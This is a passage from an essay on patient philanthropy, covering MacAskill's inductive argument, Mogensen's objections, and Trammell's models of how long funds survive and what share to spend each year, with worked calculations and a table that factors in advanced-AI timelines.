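MacAskill also expects later people to spend money better. His "inductive argument" is that people's power to do good has grown through history, mainly because their knowledge and opportunities have grown. Both will probably keep growing, so the people we could leave money to will probably be more influential than we are.

MacAskill asks what a well-educated European in 1600 should have done with money for good causes. Such a person believed that witches could summon storms, that straw produced mice, and that a murdered body would bleed when the murderer was near. He also thought slavery was natural and approved of violence against heretics. If he had tried to improve the distant future, he might well have paid for more persecution. MacAskill thinks it would have been better to pass the money on to us.

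The comparison is less clear for 1970, when people already knew that nuclear weapons could threaten civilisation. But scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after Parfit's book of 1984. Nobody yet knows how big a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Parfit himself was hopeful because he thought non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, and MacAskill sees a tension between that hope and the claim that the decisive time is now.

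A small calculation shows what better knowledge is worth. Suppose you have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for your money, which would do one unit of good, while the wrong use would do none. A later person would have an 80% chance of choosing rightly. The gain from passing the money on is

0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2

so you should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to do it. Opportunities can change too. If your best option is worth 1 unit, and a later person has an even chance of a best option worth 2 units or only 0.5, the average is 1.25 and you should wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average falls to 0.65 and you should spend the money yourself.

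Trammell warned in the interview that the best past projects are easy to identify with hindsight. Donors at the time did not know which causes later generations would admire, and donors today don't either. Howie Lempel, one of his interviewers, answered that preventing nuclear war and eradicating smallpox were already priorities for some donors in the decades after 1950, and still look like good choices. Trammell agreed there were arguments on both sides.

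A more serious weakness of the inductive argument is that opportunities may not keep growing along with knowledge. If some group locked in its values in 2060, people in 2200 could know far more than we do and still be unable to change much. Such a lock-in has never happened, so a trend that began in 1600 gives little evidence about whether one will.

### Mogensen's objections

Mogensen argues that MacAskill's definition of influentialness, the expected good a person can do by spending directly, does not fit the inductive argument. The European's scientific ignorance lowers his influence only if his own probabilities determine the expected good, but MacAskill says that ours do.

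Moral error raises a similar problem. MacAskill calls moral progress the most important reason influence has grown, yet he defines influence by what people can do, regardless of what they choose to do. A slave trader in 1600 could have spent his fortune on freeing slaves. His moral beliefs made him unlikely to do so, but they did not reduce how much good he could have done.

We could solve both problems by asking what past people would have chosen if they had tried to do the most good, a suggestion Mogensen credits to others. A donor can also avoid the problems, because she needs to predict what later people would actually do with her money, and that depends on their moral beliefs however we define influence.

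The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment. Mogensen asks whether *money* spent on recruiting them also counts, or time spent making existing altruists more powerful. A natural rule would define investment as using resources for a benefit in the distant future. But longtermists value nearly all their best projects for such benefits. On that rule, money spent today to prevent a nuclear war would largely be an investment, and longtermists would favour investing by definition.

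The line also determines whether influence counts as having grown. What we can achieve depends partly on what people did in 1600. MacAskill can call them less influential only because he leaves out the good they could do through investment, which may include much of their effect on us.

Mogensen adds that the trend is the wrong comparison, because a donor choosing between spending and investing today needs to know which does more good today. Suppose that spending a unit of resources and investing it each did 1 unit of good in 1600, and that each does 10 now. The value of spending has risen tenfold, but the donor still has no reason to prefer investing. MacAskill's history therefore gives good reason to expect later people to be wiser, but it can't establish by itself that they will use the money better than we can.

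### How long a fund can last

The heirs also have to receive the money. Trammell looked briefly at foundations and religious orders that were meant to last, and tentatively estimated that about 0.5% of them a year lost their money or drifted from their purpose. At that rate, a fund has a 37% chance of surviving for 200 years. Better judgement alone would not justify waiting that long. Even if the heirs had an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the chance that the fund survives and they choose correctly is only about 30%, half the 60% chance of choosing correctly now. The case for waiting therefore depends on growth. A 17,300-fold return, multiplied by the chance of survival, is still about 6,300-fold. But if the yearly risk were 5%, as high as the return, the fund's expected value after 200 years would be only about 60% of the original sum.

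Past attempts to leave money to later people have had mixed results. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest over a few centuries. As Trammell recalls it, Philadelphia spent its share after about a hundred years and Boston invested in low-yielding bonds. An American named Holdeen set up a trust to pay out after a thousand years, but his children sued and got the money. They argued, among other things, that the trust would end up owning the world. Islamic charitable endowments, or *waqfs*, did better. They came to hold perhaps a tenth to a quarter of some economies, including Egypt's, and ran schools and soup kitchens before governments seized many of them.

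A fund can also be too faithful to its founder. A London charity for poor Scots has continued for centuries, although poverty among Scots is no longer one of the city's main problems. If our moral beliefs are as mistaken as people's were in 1600, a fund that follows our instructions exactly would preserve our mistakes.

Trammell argues that uncertainty about returns favours investing. Money that earns a guaranteed 5% a year grows 131-fold in a century. If the return is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the average outcome is a 6,900-fold increase. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% case, so a donor who invests on this basis must accept that her fund may well achieve nothing. In the comments on *Phil Trammell*, a forum post on the same ideas, he estimated that a fund meant to raise human consumption in general might have to wait about a thousand years. He admitted that "you'd probably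 never make it", even though the policy had the highest expected value.

### How much to spend each year

Donors don't have to choose between spending everything and saving everything. The forum post *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists four reasons to prefer earlier giving: extinction, seizure of the money, drift in values, and changes in the opportunities to do good. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, studied how such risks should affect the timing of gifts. The simplest case is a single donor whose opportunities stay equally good. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the standard formula for the share of a fund to spend each year:

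share = (*r*γ − *r* + δ) ÷ γ

Here *r* is the return on investment, δ is the yearly rate at which the money is likely to become useless to the donor, and γ measures how quickly the benefits of extra spending fall. If γ is 1, doubling a year's spending halves the good that the next dollar does, and if γ is 2, doubling it cuts that good to a quarter.

When γ is 1, the return cancels out and the share equals δ. A donor who faces a total risk of 1% a year should then spend 1% of the fund each year and invest the rest. If γ is too low, the formula gives a share of zero or less, and no best plan exists because waiting a little longer always seems better. With a 5% return and a 0.5% risk, this happens when γ is 0.9 or less.

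The table applies the formula to a 5% return. Its last two rows add the chance of advanced AI to Trammell's 0.5%, on the strong assumption that money saved for charity becomes useless once such AI arrives.

| Situation | Yearly risk (δ) | Share to spend if γ = 1 | Share to spend if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure and drift only | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Also a 40% chance of advanced AI by 2050 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
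| Also an even chance of advanced AI within five years | 14.4% | 14.4% | 9.7% |

Someone who expects the transition within five years has little to gain from waiting, since a 5% annual return adds only 28% in that time. Trammell agrees that a near transition would be a strong reason to spend now. He also notes that AI could make savings more valuable by making property safer or creating better uses for money. The figures in the table's last two rows would then be too high.

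In the interview, Trammell recalled roughly estimating that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their resources a year, which he thought was a little too fast. In his formal model, patient donors should spend even less at first if impatient donors support the same cause, because the impatient donors will fund the early years anyway. The law may not allow this, since American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. Trammell finds that when impatient donors control most of a cause's money, such a minimum can cost a patient donor almost as much as confiscation.

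### What each view recommends

If the present is a normal period, wars, epidemics and slumps will keep coming, and it is worth working steadily to make each less harmful. Palmer's example of reducing "100% harm to 70% harm" is the right kind of goal. A donor with this view would spend a modest share of their money every year and keep a reserve for emergencies.

The hinge view favours concentrating effort now only if the decisive time is close. Trammell would still invest if the next 400 years were all equally critical, because a fund could do far more in year 350. Spending most of the money now is justified only if the next decade or so is unusually important compared with the decades after it. Parfit's claim about the next few centuries is too broad to show that. Someone who expects the decisive moment in 2035 might save for a few years. The forum post *Patient vs urgent longtermism has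 little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively advises both patient and urgent donors to spend, though it finds the case for saving slightly stronger for urgent donors. However, some work has to start before the critical year, because experts need training and research has to be done in sequence.

A fund that depends on banks and courts might fail if civilisation collapsed. Seeds, tools, printed manuals and people who know how to farm would be more useful. MacAskill thinks civilisation would very probably recover. Several societies invented farming independently, and industry followed within thousands of years, which is short compared with how long a mammal species lasts. Coal would not run out, since one American mine still holds more than the whole world burned between 1770 and 1830. If he is right, preparation would mainly save lives and shorten the recovery.

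Some projects are useful on all three views:

- Early detection of new pathogens and cleaner indoor air would reduce deaths in ordinary epidemics. They would also make an engineered pandemic less dangerous and help to keep essential workers alive in a crisis.
- Preventing war between nuclear powers would avert the worst disaster of a normal century and one of the likeliest causes of collapse. It would also leave governments freer to cooperate on AI.
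- Food reserves and crops that need few imported supplies would help after a failed harvest, and could keep many people alive after a nuclear war.

These projects need not be the best choice on any one view. A person who is almost certain that AI will transform the world by 2030 should probably put most of her effort there. Someone less certain has good reason to divide her resources, because the first money spent on a neglected problem usually does more good than the last money spent on a popular one.

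Research can also be worth funding on every view, but some of it can wait. Trammell points out that a 20-year study of how best to spend money a century from now could begin in year 80, when the fund would be much larger. A study of whether to spend or save has to come first, because donors already make that choice every year.
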